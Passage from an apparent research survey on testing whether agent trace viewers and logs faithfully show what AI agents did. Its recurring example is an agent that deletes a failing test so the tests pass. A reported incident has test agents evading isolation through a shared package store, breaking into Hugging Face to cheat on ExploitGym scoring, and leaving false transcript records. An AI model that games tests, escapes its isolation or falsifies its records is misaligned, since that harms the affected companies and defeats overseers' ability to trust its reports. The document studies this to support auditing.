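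[C(5,3) × C(6,1) + C(5,4)] / C(11,4) = (60 + 5) / 330 ≈ 0.20

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The result is still encouraging, because the mismatch between the success message and the unchanged code is a good reason to expect such a benefit.

### When readers rate faithfulness

Readers' ratings may not show how faithful a display is. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) collected such ratings for reasoning text on questions about dates and overlapping events. Four groups of 25 people saw the same five questions and answers, but each group saw a different kind of reasoning. The first group saw raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the second a summary of it, the third an explanation that a model wrote afterwards, and the fourth correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant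 facts.

| Reasoning text | No major gaps or missing steps | Consistent with the facts provided |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 3.33 | 3.34 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.24 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.26 | 4.29 |
| Correct reasoning from a program | 4.72 | 4.84 |

The ratings run from 1 to 5, and Bhambri and colleagues group both questions under "faithfulness". The researchers had asked a model to summarise the raw reasoning in fewer than 100 words, so the summaries probably left steps out, but readers rated them as having fewer gaps than the raw reasoning. Each group saw only one kind of text, so nobody could compare a summary with its original to see what was missing.

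These ratings probably reflect how easily the text reads. People who saw the raw reasoning also reported far more frustration, 4.58 against 2.04 for the summaries. Treating the ratings as evidence of faithfulness would confuse it with plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. A reader might have given a high rating even to the summary in which Panfilov and colleagues found an invented value.

Bhambri and colleagues report significance tests only for the comparison between the raw reasoning and the program's correct reasoning. The advantage of the summaries is large, but it is less certain without such a test. The task was answering questions from a short text, and ratings of agent runs might differ. Even so, high user ratings for a vendor's condensed view are evidence only that people find it clear.

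### Why errors get past readers

Many people treat a sensible process as proof of a correct result. In the second Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A good plan makes a correct result more likely, but each step can go wrong. If a run has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time independently, all ten succeed in about 60 per cent of runs (0.95^10). A display that shows the plan without the details of each step looks much the same in the 40 per cent of runs where at least one step fails.

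This may be why participants did worst with the Flowchart, although the unbalanced tasks make it hard to be sure. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour with HANSEL. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without checking whether it had done them correctly.

People also check the parts that are easiest to check. In the third Magentic-UI study, nine of the 12 participants verified parts such as calculations but missed errors elsewhere. If an agent guesses that a youth ticket costs 20 dollars and correctly works out that four visits cost 80 dollars, a reader who checks the multiplication will become more confident, even though the price is a guess.

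Long traces give people another reason to look at only part of the record. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps, about 3 of 12 in an average run, contained evidence for the answer. The rest included failed attempts, blocked pages and scrolling. One person who tried ReTrace said of raw reasoning, "I just give up on reading it".

Readers therefore need some way to choose which steps to open. Many participants in the first Magentic-UI study looked at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This saves time when errors look strange, but a plausible wrong answer gives them no reason to open the trace. Even when people notice a warning sign, they may disregard it. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

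A tool that chooses the evidence for the reader adds errors of its own. HANSEL uses a model to select the pages that mattered. It found 86 per cent of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and about one in five of the pages it selected were not evidence. If it misses a page that contradicts the agent's answer, someone reading quickly may find its selection more convincing than the full trace.

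Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader has nothing to examine. The constructed viewer shows a plausible sequence from the edit to "Tests passed", and nothing indicates that the deletion is missing. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study described this difficulty when discussing whether the agent's search was complete: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

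A display can show that some kinds of information are missing by reserving a place for them. The redesigned Magentic-UI checklist distinguishes requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which the agent found no information. When the list of assumptions was short or empty, two participants suspected that it was missing something. In another run, an agent named a bar near a museum from memory. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, which should prompt the reader to check it. But a reserved place helps only with omissions that the designer expected, and none of these experiments removed an event from a display to see whether readers would notice.

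### Checking at other times

Magentic-UI also lets people intervene before a run ends. They can edit the plan, answer the agent's questions, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. The timing matters. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

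| When the person checks | What they can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, by approving a plan | A wrong approach | Many choices arise only later |
| When the agent asks a question | A choice that depends on the user | The agent has to recognise that there is a choice |
| Before a risky action | An irreversible mistake | The software has to recognise the risk |
| Throughout, by watching | Anything visible on the screen | It takes as long as the run |
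| Afterwards, by reading the trace | A wrong result | The damage may already be done |

These studies don't compare the strategies directly, so the table describes what each makes possible, not how well it works. On plan approval, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. That fits the results on sensible-looking processes, since a person who has approved a plan may be even more inclined to accept its outcome.

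Watching an agent throughout its run is unrealistic for most work. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study wanted to do something else while the agent ran. They appreciated questions from the agent, but two of them wanted to answer several at once instead of being interrupted repeatedly. A sensible compromise for the aquarium task would be for the agent to ask about residence before it calculates a price, and to list smaller assumptions beside the answer.

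### How far the results carry over

Samples of 11 to 20 people can reveal a large effect, such as VibeTrace's, but not a modest one. The participants were mostly students, researchers or technology workers, many with experience of AI agents. Less experienced people might trust a display more or be more cautious. Researchers also designed several of the displays they tested, and participants may have known which one the researchers hoped would perform best.

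The tasks were short, and most had a single correct answer. Real users sometimes change their minds about what they want. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and was content with five. The researchers would count this as a wrong result, but the user might not. Participants in two of the studies had five minutes for each task, and a run that lasts for hours can contain far more actions than anyone could inspect in that time.

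The agents in these studies also ran on models that are no longer the strongest, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models should give fewer wrong answers, leaving fewer errors for readers to miss. But people will also give them longer tasks, and the remaining errors may be more plausible. The studies can't show which of these changes matters more.

Participants knew that they were looking for errors, and in the third Magentic-UI study half of the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, errors may be much rarer. Suppose a person uses the existing display to check 1,000 runs, 50 of which have wrong results, and does as well as the participants did. The expected results are:

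Errors found = 50 × 13/24 ≈ 27

Errors missed = 50 − 27 = 23

Correct results rejected = 950 × 2/24 ≈ 79

At the participants' pace, this would take about 57 hours, or roughly two hours for each error found. Few people would keep that up. One participant admitted that they can switch off mentally when using such systems, and several said they would not put the same effort into checking everyday tasks.

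However, the experiments may underestimate how well people find errors. The researchers chose most of the tasks, often from existing benchmarks, so participants had little personal knowledge to compare with the agent's assumptions. Someone buying aquarium tickets for their own family knows where the family lives, and may notice at once that the agent has used the wrong prices.

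## How can these tools be tested for omission and distortion?

When a reader misses an error in a run, the display may have shown it or left it out. Telling these cases apart requires testing the display itself, and testers rarely have a full list of what happened in the run. Researchers who test debuggers and profilers for ordinary software usually lack such a list too, but they have found ways to expose errors in those tools without one.

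### Debuggers that contradict themselves

A debugger for ordinary software pauses a program at each line and shows the line, the values of the variables and the function calls that led there. The processor runs machine instructions, which a compiler produces from those lines along with debug information that links each instruction to a line. An optimising compiler also moves, merges and deletes instructions to make the program faster. If it moves an instruction without updating the link, the debugger can display a line that never ran.

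Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?*, describe Debug², a tool that finds such errors automatically. It generates a random program, compiles one version with optimisation and one without, and steps through both in the debugger. The two displays will differ, but the program takes no input and always does the same thing, so some differences are almost certainly errors. Debug² checks four rules, and the second column of this table adapts them to agents:

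| With optimisation, the debugger must not show | Equivalent error in an agent viewer |
|---|---|
| A line that the unoptimised version never reached | A step that never took place |
| A calling function that never led to that line | A tool call under the wrong subagent |
| A variable that should not be visible at that line | A message that the model had not yet received |
| A function input with a value it never had | A tool argument that no call contained |

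Debug² exposed 23 bugs in the LLVM toolchain (a compiler and its debugger), eight in the GNU toolchain and three in Rust's. Of the LLVM bugs, 16 were in the compiler, which writes the record, and seven were in the debugger, which displays it. About half of the compiler bugs were also present in a version released in 2017, so they may have misled people for years.

The number of failed checks is a poor measure of the number of faults. When LLVM was tested on 1,000 programs, three bugs caused 1,941 of the 1,956 rule violations. After developers fixed 14 of the reported bugs, the same programs produced seven violations. One misplaced hook in an agent recorder could likewise cause hundreds of errors, so testers should group errors by cause before comparing tools.

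Di Luna and colleagues found another bug by pairing the GNU compiler with LLVM's debugger, which displayed two calls to a function that the program called once. The same approach would suit agent tools that share the OpenTelemetry format. A tester could open a log from one vendor's recorder in another vendor's viewer to see whether the two companies interpreted the format differently.

The rules detect inventions but not omissions. In symbols, the first one is:

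lines shown with optimisation ⊆ lines shown without it ∪ {no line information}

A debugger that displayed no lines at all would satisfy this rule. Most violations occurred at two mild levels of optimisation. Di Luna and colleagues suggest that stronger optimisation discards more line information, which leaves less to contradict. An agent viewer could also reduce its contradictions by hiding more of the run, so testers need to check for omissions separately.

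People sometimes disagree about what a tool should display. In one test program, one line should never run according to the source code, but the optimised program executes it early in case it needs the result. Showing the line would confuse a programmer who reads the source, but hiding it would misrepresent what the processor did. An agent viewer would have the same problem if a scaffold started a tool call before the model had finished its response, then discarded the result. Before testing, somebody has to decide whether that call counts as an event, which might not matter for a web search but would for a payment.

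### Profilers that disagree

A profiler measures where a program spends its time. The common kind interrupts the program at intervals and records which method (a named piece of the program) is running. If a method appears in 20 per cent of these samples, the profiler reports that the method takes 20 per cent of the time.

In 2010, Mytkowicz and colleagues found that four Java profilers identified different methods as taking the most time. *Improving accuracy of Java profilers* (2010), a programmer's blog post about the study, attributes this mainly to all four sampling only at "yield points", places where Java can safely pause the program. Compilers leave yield points out of some loops to save time, so a profiler that tried to sample such a loop had to wait until the loop finished, and could then credit its running time to a different method.

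Newer profilers are designed to avoid this bias, but they still give conflicting results. In *Don’t Trust Your Profiler*, Burchell, Larose and colleagues (2023) tested six of them on 14 small programs, with 30 runs of each. A profiler usually reported the same busiest method in every run, but different profilers often reported different ones. When they conflict, at least one must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. A tool can therefore be wrong even when its results are consistent.

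Mytkowicz and colleagues found a way to test a single profiler. They added a known amount of work to a method, in the form of a calculation of Fibonacci numbers, and checked whether the profiler reported the extra time in the right place. This works even if nobody knows the correct original profile, because the tester only has to predict the change. If a method takes a share *s* of the running time and the tester makes it *k* times slower, its new share should be:

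new share = ks / (1 − s + ks)

If a method takes 20 per cent of a program's running time, doubling the method's running time should raise its share to 0.4/1.2, or about 33 per cent. A profiler that still reports 20 per cent has not detected the change.

*Divining Profiler Accuracy* (Burchell and Marr, 2025) explains why this method has become unreliable. The compiler treats the added calculation as part of the program and may optimise the surrounding code differently, so the tester changes more than intended. Burchell and Marr instead add the delay to the machine code without changing how the compiler optimises the program.

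Two tests checked four profilers by deliberately slowing programs. The first slowed the whole program evenly, which should leave each method's share of the running time unchanged. In 13 of 14 programs, all four profilers stayed within five percentage points of the expected shares. The second slowed individual blocks of code, which should raise the share of the method that contains them. Three profilers detected most of these changes correctly, but JProfiler attributed most of them to the wrong method.

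*Can we know whether a profiler is accurate* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives the example of slowing a method called hasSome. Async-profiler reported the slowdown accurately, JProfiler assigned it to the method that calls hasSome, and YourKit showed almost no change. JProfiler had done well in the first test, so a display that stays steady when it should can still misreport a real change.

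### From profilers to agent viewers

The tests below are proposals that adapt these and other methods to agent viewers. Numbers without a named source come from constructed examples.

| Test | Stages it covers | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted run with known events | Capture to display | Faults that appear only in conditions the script lacks |
| Many planted events | Capture and storage, or every stage if the tester also checks the screen | Losses among kinds of event that nobody planted |
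| Two independent recorders | Capture and storage | Events that neither recorder can observe |
| Change test | Condensation and display, or every stage if the tester changes the run itself | An error that stays the same before and after the change |
| Reader test | Display and the person reading it | The stage that lost an event, unless the tester also checks the log |

### Scripted runs

In a scripted run, a program replaces the language model and returns responses the tester wrote in advance, while the scaffold, recorder and viewer stay the same. The tester then knows which events should occur, and can repeat the run as often as necessary without paying for a model. Hagar's TRACE framework supports this by letting a researcher replace both the model and the tools with fixed responses and run an entire experiment offline.

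The first column of this table lists the seven events in Khare's proposed test session. The other columns give suggestions for turning these events into a test.

| Scripted event | A faithful display shows | A fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A command fails | The command and its error | A neutral line such as "Ran 1 command" |
| The agent retries it | Two attempts, in order | One successful attempt |
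| A file changes | The path and the change | Only the agent's statement that it made the change |
| A test produces a result | The test runner's own output | "Passed" after a run with no tests |
| The scaffold blocks an action | A request that the scaffold refused | An action that seems to have happened |
| A filter redacts a field | A mark where the text was | An empty field, as if there had been no text |
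| A person corrects the agent | The correction, with the person as its source | A change of mind by the agent |

A script describes what should happen, so the tester also has to confirm that it did. If the script calls for deleting a file that the agent's account has no permission to delete, a display that shows no deletion is correct. The tester can check the project's files to see whether the file was deleted, and a test server's records to confirm that a request arrived.

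A tester can find losses at capture and storage by comparing the confirmed events with the log, and later losses by comparing the log with the screen. Because the tester knows everything the scripted agent did, any extra item on the screen is an invention. A scripted run is therefore one of the few ways to measure both rates defined at the start.

The tester should also check the contents of each record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) uses the action coverage rate to measure whether actions appear in the record, and record fidelity to measure whether enough fields survive to reconstruct them. Suppose a log contains all ten of a script's database queries, but only four entries include the query and the returned data. Coverage is 100 per cent, but an auditor could reconstruct only 40 per cent of the queries. A log with OpenTelemetry's default settings could have even lower fidelity, since recording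 the arguments and results of tool calls is opt-in.

Some recorders make the contents of a model call easier to check without storing them in full. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), the record of a call can include a short preview of the prompt and a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the text. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. A tester who knows the exact scripted prompt can calculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one. A mismatch proves that the recorded prompt differs from the expected one but doesn't show where.

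*When Agentic Executions Fail* adds faults to agent runs for a different purpose, to test whether software can detect and locate them in Langfuse traces. A detector may miss a fault because the detector is poor or because the trace lacks the evidence, so a tester should look for the fault in the raw trace first. The paper also removes the markers of the added faults from the traces, along with any field that would reveal the answer. This step is worth copying. Without it, a viewer whose summaries come from a language model might report the deletion of "planted_file_7" because of its suspicious name, but omit the deletion of an ordinary file.

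Scripted runs tend to be short and orderly, which makes them easier for a viewer to show accurately. For the same reason, Burchell and colleagues describe their small, predictable programs as a best case for profilers. A useful set of scripts should also include a conversation long enough to trigger compaction, several agents working at once, and a process that crashes halfway through a tool call.

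### Planted events and rare losses

A missing hook loses the same kind of event every time, so one scripted event is enough to expose it. Other losses happen only occasionally, such as when the connection to the logging service drops. To find these, a tester has to script many events and give each one a unique marker, such as a numbered filename, to search for in the log.

Suppose the tester plants 100 events and finds all 100. The recorder may still lose some events, and the test was too small to show it. If it loses each event independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing none of *n* events is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

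upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 planted events, the bound is about 3 per cent. A recorder that lost events at that rate would lose about 60 in a run of 2,000. Dividing 3 by the number of planted events gives almost the same bound and is easier to remember.

The formula also gives the number of events needed to detect a particular loss rate. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss when the recorder loses 1 per cent of events, the tester needs:

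n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 events are enough. If one of them is missing, the upper bound on the loss rate rises to about 1.6 per cent.

These numbers apply only to the kinds of event that the tester planted. If 90 of the 100 planted events were file reads and ten were deletions, a perfect result would still be consistent with a loss rate for deletions of up to 26 per cent. A sensible plan is to plant at least one event of every kind to find permanent gaps, then repeat the most important kinds 299 times each. These repetitions cost little with a scripted model.

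The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, which is often false. Suppose a recorder sends events in batches of 50, and a dropped connection loses a whole batch. A test with 300 events in one run then covers only six batches. If all six arrive, the upper bound for lost batches is 39 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for 300 independent events. The tester should therefore spread the events over many runs. For losses during crashes, each crash counts as one trial, however many events surround it.

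A tool's known limits are good places to plant test events. Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe cuts off encrypted-traffic records at about 128 KiB, so a tester could send one message just below that size and one just above it, each with a marker at the end. The longer message will lose its marker, and the tester can check whether the viewer shows that text is missing. AgentLoupe also uses keywords to recognise prompts in network traffic, so a tester could send an ordinary web service a request containing those keywords and check whether AgentLoupe wrongly records it as an agent's prompt.

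Testers can also plant events in a live agent's run, which shows how the recorder performs under a realistic load. But the agent must not notice them. If it sees an error from a planted command, it may start investigating, much as the added Fibonacci calculation could change what the compiler did. Testers can avoid this by planting events with a small program that runs beside the agent and changes files the agent never reads, provided the recorder is supposed to observe such programs. This kind of test can't measure inventions, because nobody has a complete list of what the live agent did.

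### Two independent recorders

Comparing two recorders' logs of the same run can give an estimate of how many events both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next.

Suppose recorder A logs 90 events, recorder B logs 80, and 72 events appear in both logs. A therefore recorded 72 of B's 80 events, or 90 per cent. If A is just as good at recording the events that B missed, its 90 events are 90 per cent of the total:

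estimated total = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

The two logs together contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different events, so an estimated two events are in neither log. With numbers this small, chance makes the estimate uncertain, and the true total could easily be anywhere from 98 to about 103.

The estimate depends on the recorders failing independently. This table shows what happens when they don't, or when the tester makes mistakes in comparing their logs:

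| Situation | A | B | Matched | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| As above, plus 20 events that neither can observe | 90 | 80 | 72 | 100 | 120 |
| Both record all 50 short events, but each loses 60% of the 50 long ones | 70 | 70 | 58 | 84 | 100 |
| Independent losses, but the tester fails to match eight pairs | 90 | 80 | 64 | 112.5 | 100 |

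In the second row, the 20 extra events appear in neither log, so the tester still estimates that two events were missed by both recorders, when the actual number is 22. In the third row, both recorders tend to miss the same events, though there is no complete blind spot. The two logs together contain 82 different events, and the estimate is that two or three were missed by both, when the actual number is 18.

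*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a suitable pair of recorders. One collects each session's records from the application. The other is strace, a Linux tool that lists a program's system calls and can follow every child process. They observe different parts of the system, so they should share fewer blind spots than two hooks in the same scaffold.

The strace log and an application log could still omit the same event. The strace settings cover 15 kinds of system call, including those that delete a file but not those that rename one. If an agent's Python script replaced a settings file by renaming a new file over it, strace would record the script running and writing the new file, but not the replacement. An application log that recorded only the command "run the script" would miss the replacement too.

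Two application-level tracers would be a worse choice. Zheng and colleagues point out that such tools, including Langfuse and LangSmith, can't observe what happens outside the agent's process. Pairing them would produce a reassuring estimate that leaves out every upload by a child process. A similar problem affects the profilers in the 2023 comparison. Three of the six gave very similar results on all but two programs, but two of those three read the program's state through the same internal Java function, and the third has similar limitations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

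Events are hard to match when the recorders use different units. One shell command can cause thousands of system calls, so the tester has to choose events that both recorders should identify, such as file deletions or new network connections. Missed matches raise the estimate, as in the last row of the table, and can make a good recorder look worse than it is.

A tester can plant known events in a run to check whether two recorders tend to lose the same ones. If recorder A loses 10 of 100 planted events and recorder B loses 20, they would both lose about two if their failures were independent. If B loses all 10 that A lost, the tester should not trust the estimate for real runs. The check covers only the kinds of event the tester planted, so it will also miss any blind spot that nobody has thought of.

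### Change tests

A change test compares two displays and doesn't need a complete list of events. The tester changes one thing and checks whether the display changes as it should. Burchell and Marr's two profiler tests work this way: a profiler should show the same shares of run time when the whole program slows evenly, and different shares when only one part slows. Another change test randomises a model's weights and runs a readout tool again to see whether its output changes.

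Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, give three rules for charts that can serve as a basis for such tests:

- **Invariance:** storing the same data differently must not change the picture. They call a failure a "hallucinator", because the picture gives an impression that has no basis in the data.
- **Unambiguity:** different data must produce a different picture. A change in the data that remains invisible is a "confuser".
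- **Correspondence:** important changes in the data must be easy to see, and obvious changes in the picture must mean something. A picture that hides an important change is a "jumbler", and one that makes an unimportant change look important is a "misleader".

Charts of the percentage of men and the percentage of women who work in senior management in several countries illustrate invariance. In a chart that lists the countries, changing their order gives a different impression, although the figures are the same. A scatterplot looks the same whatever the order.

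All three rules come from one equation:

v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

For an agent viewer, α is a change to the run, r₁ and r₂ are two ways of storing the run, v turns the stored log into a display, and ω is the resulting change on the screen. Each side of the equation applies its steps from right to left. On the left, the tester changes the run, stores it and displays it. On the right, the tester stores and displays the original run, then applies the matching change to the screen. The two displays should be the same. If α leaves the run unchanged, ω must leave the screen unchanged, however the run is stored. Any α that does change the run must also change the screen.

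These are some constructed tests for agent viewers:

| Change | Required result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write the same timestamped records to the file in a different order | The same display | The steps change places (hallucinator) |
| Send two identical payments instead of one | Two payments | One payment (confuser) |
| Make 50 tests fail instead of one | A clearly visible difference | A small change in text that only appears after a click (jumbler) |
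| Add one file read to a run of 500 steps | One more step | The whole diagram rearranges itself (misleader) |

Kindlmann and Scheidegger's second rule is too strict for condensed views, which always hide some differences. The tester should apply it only to changes that alter the answer to a reader's question. Two versions of the constructed run, one with a deletion and one with a real repair, produced the same eight items. The view would fail the test if the question were whether the agent fixed the function, but pass if it were which files the agent read before its first edit. The tester must also decide whether a difference counts if it appears only in the full log, one click away.

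Summaries by a language model need repeated trials because their wording varies even when the log stays the same. A tester could generate 20 summaries of a run with a deletion and 20 of the same run without it. If 17 of the first group and none of the second mention a deletion, the summariser responds to the change. But three of the first 20 summaries (15 per cent) would still fail to tell readers about the deletion, and a test with only one summary of each run would probably miss this problem.

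Editing a stored log and reloading the viewer takes only seconds, so developers can run many of these tests after every update. These edits test only condensation and display. To test capture and storage as well, the tester has to change the scripted run.

A change test can miss an error that affects both displays equally. For example, a viewer that reports costs in cents but labels them as dollars will still correctly show that one run cost twice as much as another, although both figures are 100 times too high. Only a comparison with the true cost would expose the error.

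### Testing the reader's answers

Readers can overlook correct information because of how a display presents it, so the final test is whether they answer questions about the run correctly. Scripted runs make this easier to test because the tester knows the answers. With a scripted run, the tester can also remove an event and check whether readers notice, which the user studies of Magentic-UI, HANSEL and similar tools did not do.

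A tester could prepare three displays of the constructed run and show each to a different group. Everyone would then say whether the agent repaired the function, answering "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

| Display | Right response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All ten events | No | The reader overlooked or misread the evidence |
| Everything except the deletion and the test runs after it | Can't tell | The reader filled the gap with a guess |
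| The same gap, with the note "3 steps hidden" | Can't tell, or no after opening the hidden steps | The reader ignored the note |

If the second group mostly answers "yes" and the third mostly doesn't, the note works. Readers need the option to answer "can't tell", or the test would count cautious readers as wrong. The groups also need to see some runs in which the agent succeeded and the display is complete, since otherwise people could score well by distrusting everything.

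The formula for planted events also applies to readers. If none of 20 people in a group is misled by the gap, the true share of people who would be misled could still be as high as 14 per cent. A developer could first screen many versions of a display cheaply by using language models as readers, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did with their condensed view. Human readers are still needed to test whether a grey note at the edge of the screen is too faint, or whether a tired person would scroll past it, because a model that receives the display as text can't be used to test either.

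Testers can also measure whether acting on the display helps. Mytkowicz and colleagues judged profiles partly by whether they were "actionable", meaning that they pointed to methods worth optimising. *Improving accuracy of Java profilers* describes its writer's experience of improving code that profilers had identified as slow, with no visible effect, and of speeding up programs with changes that the profilers had indicated would be useless. For an agent viewer, the tester could plant a fault in the scaffold, have developers try to find and repair it with the viewer, and run the agent again. A successful repair is better evidence than a correct description of the fault, because a developer can repeat a line from the screen without knowing what is wrong.

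Readers can also answer correctly without relying on the viewer. Most agents that report repairing a test have probably repaired it, so a reader asked whether the repair happened can often guess "yes" and be right. The tester should therefore ask another group to answer using only the task description and the agent's final message. If that group does as well as the people who had the viewer, the questions were too easy to guess, and the scores are weak evidence about the viewer.

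## How far can a log be trusted after an incident?

A tester can repeat a scripted run if its log is poor, but investigators of an incident have only the records that survive, and someone may have had a reason to change them. Investigators can largely rely on cryptography to detect changes made to a log after it was written, but not to establish that the log was accurate and complete to begin with.

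### Chaining entries together

The hashes that let a tester check a recorded prompt can also protect a whole log. In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash, or code, of the entry before it, and its own code covers both its content and that stored code:

code of entry n = H(content of entry n, code of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. This example uses three events from the constructed run, with invented four-character codes. Real codes are much longer.

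| Entry | Content | Stored code of the previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran tests: 1 failed | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deleted test file | 7c1e | b3a9 |
| 3 | Ran tests: 0 failed | b3a9 | 52d0 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Read test file". Anyone who recalculates its code gets, say, e81f, but entry 3 still stores b3a9, so the chain is broken at that point.

A careful forger would also put e81f into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's code, which might become 04bb. The new chain would have no break, so only someone who had kept the old final code, 52d0, somewhere else could tell that the log had changed. The same is true if the forger removes entry 3, because the first two entries are still a valid chain. The protection therefore depends on keeping the latest code where the forger can't reach it.

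### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking one entry against the final code of a hash chain means recalculating every code after it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. Software calculates a code for each entry, combines the codes in pairs, calculates a new code for each pair, and repeats this until one code, called the root, is left. With four entries, whose codes are a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

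To prove that the third entry is in the log, its keeper supplies that entry along with d and H(a, b). Anyone who has the root can check the proof by recalculating the root from these. Each doubling of the log adds only one code to the proof, so the proof for a log of 17,600 entries needs 15 codes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a tree of this kind for logs kept by an untrusted party. The log's keeper must prove to outsiders that a given entry is still present and that the current log only adds to the version they saw earlier. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that proving one entry's presence might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes.

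The outsiders, often called witnesses, keep copies of the roots. If a company shows one version of a log to a regulator and another to a customer, the two can discover this by comparing roots. A witness doesn't need to read the log, which helps with the privacy problem of detailed records. A person affected by one action could receive the entry for that action and its proof without seeing the other entries.

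A witness protects only the entries that were in the log when the witness last received a root. If it receives a root every hour, a forger has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. The constructed run might last only a few minutes, so it could start and finish between two roots.

### False when written, or never written

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the scaffold had written "Tests passed" into the log after the test runner printed "0 failed", the chain would later prove only that the log had contained "Tests passed" from the start. The chain also wouldn't reveal that the scaffold had trimmed the context, because the trimming was never logged. Khare, whose recorder can add a hash chain to the events it captures, therefore recommends showing the integrity check's result beside the statement of coverage.

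Two precautions help where hashing can't. One is to keep the log on a machine where the agent has no account, because an agent that can delete a test file can also delete a log in the same folder. The other is to compare records made by different systems. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless command and a server logs an upload from the agent's machine at the same moment, the transcript is false or incomplete.

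In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence was split between the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its monitoring software detected the intrusion by correlating separate warning signals. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which was investigating its own agents, realised the agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

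Hugging Face also compared records to work out what had happened. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these actions from logs the agents had left on an outside server and matched them with its own platform's logs. The agents did not control the platform's logs in the same way, so agreement between the two sets is better evidence than either alone. The total counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

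### The records of 1,200 agents

The fullest public account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. It reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators also measured how much of the agents' activity their evidence covered, which makes the report an unusually detailed test of agent records.

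The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each has to break into a program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

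The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, including the full chains of thought. Most of the agents were instances of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting the messages took interpretation because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The copy of the board held 1.2 million entries, and 87 per cent of them were fragments of files. When Wijk and colleagues identified the individual messages and whole files, files were only about 9 per cent of the total. A dashboard that counted entries would make it look as if the agents did little except send files, when they mostly asked questions and shared ideas.

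### Replacing the first set of transcripts

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses that the agents used. This is a sensible way to find the agents that carried out the attack, but it could miss an agent that organised others or researched ways to cheat, because that agent might use none of those words.

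Wijk and colleagues checked the set of transcripts against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and found the sender's transcript for only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, found the sender's transcript for a quarter of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

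The smaller test had only three successes in 15, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI's extra finds also show that a search may fail because the searcher didn't look hard enough, rather than because the transcript is missing. Still, both tests indicated that most of the relevant activity was missing, which was enough to justify asking for more data.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The search this time was for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the message board's location, so it selected agents by where they communicated rather than by what they did.

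Greenblatt wrote on X that the team learned only on this last visit, from the larger set, about the agents' main projects, one agent that had coordinated many others, and false records in the transcripts. Even if the first set was entirely accurate, the way OpenAI selected it could have misled readers about all three.

### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their test on the final collection. They drew 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

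| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action | 93 |
| Found the probable author, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

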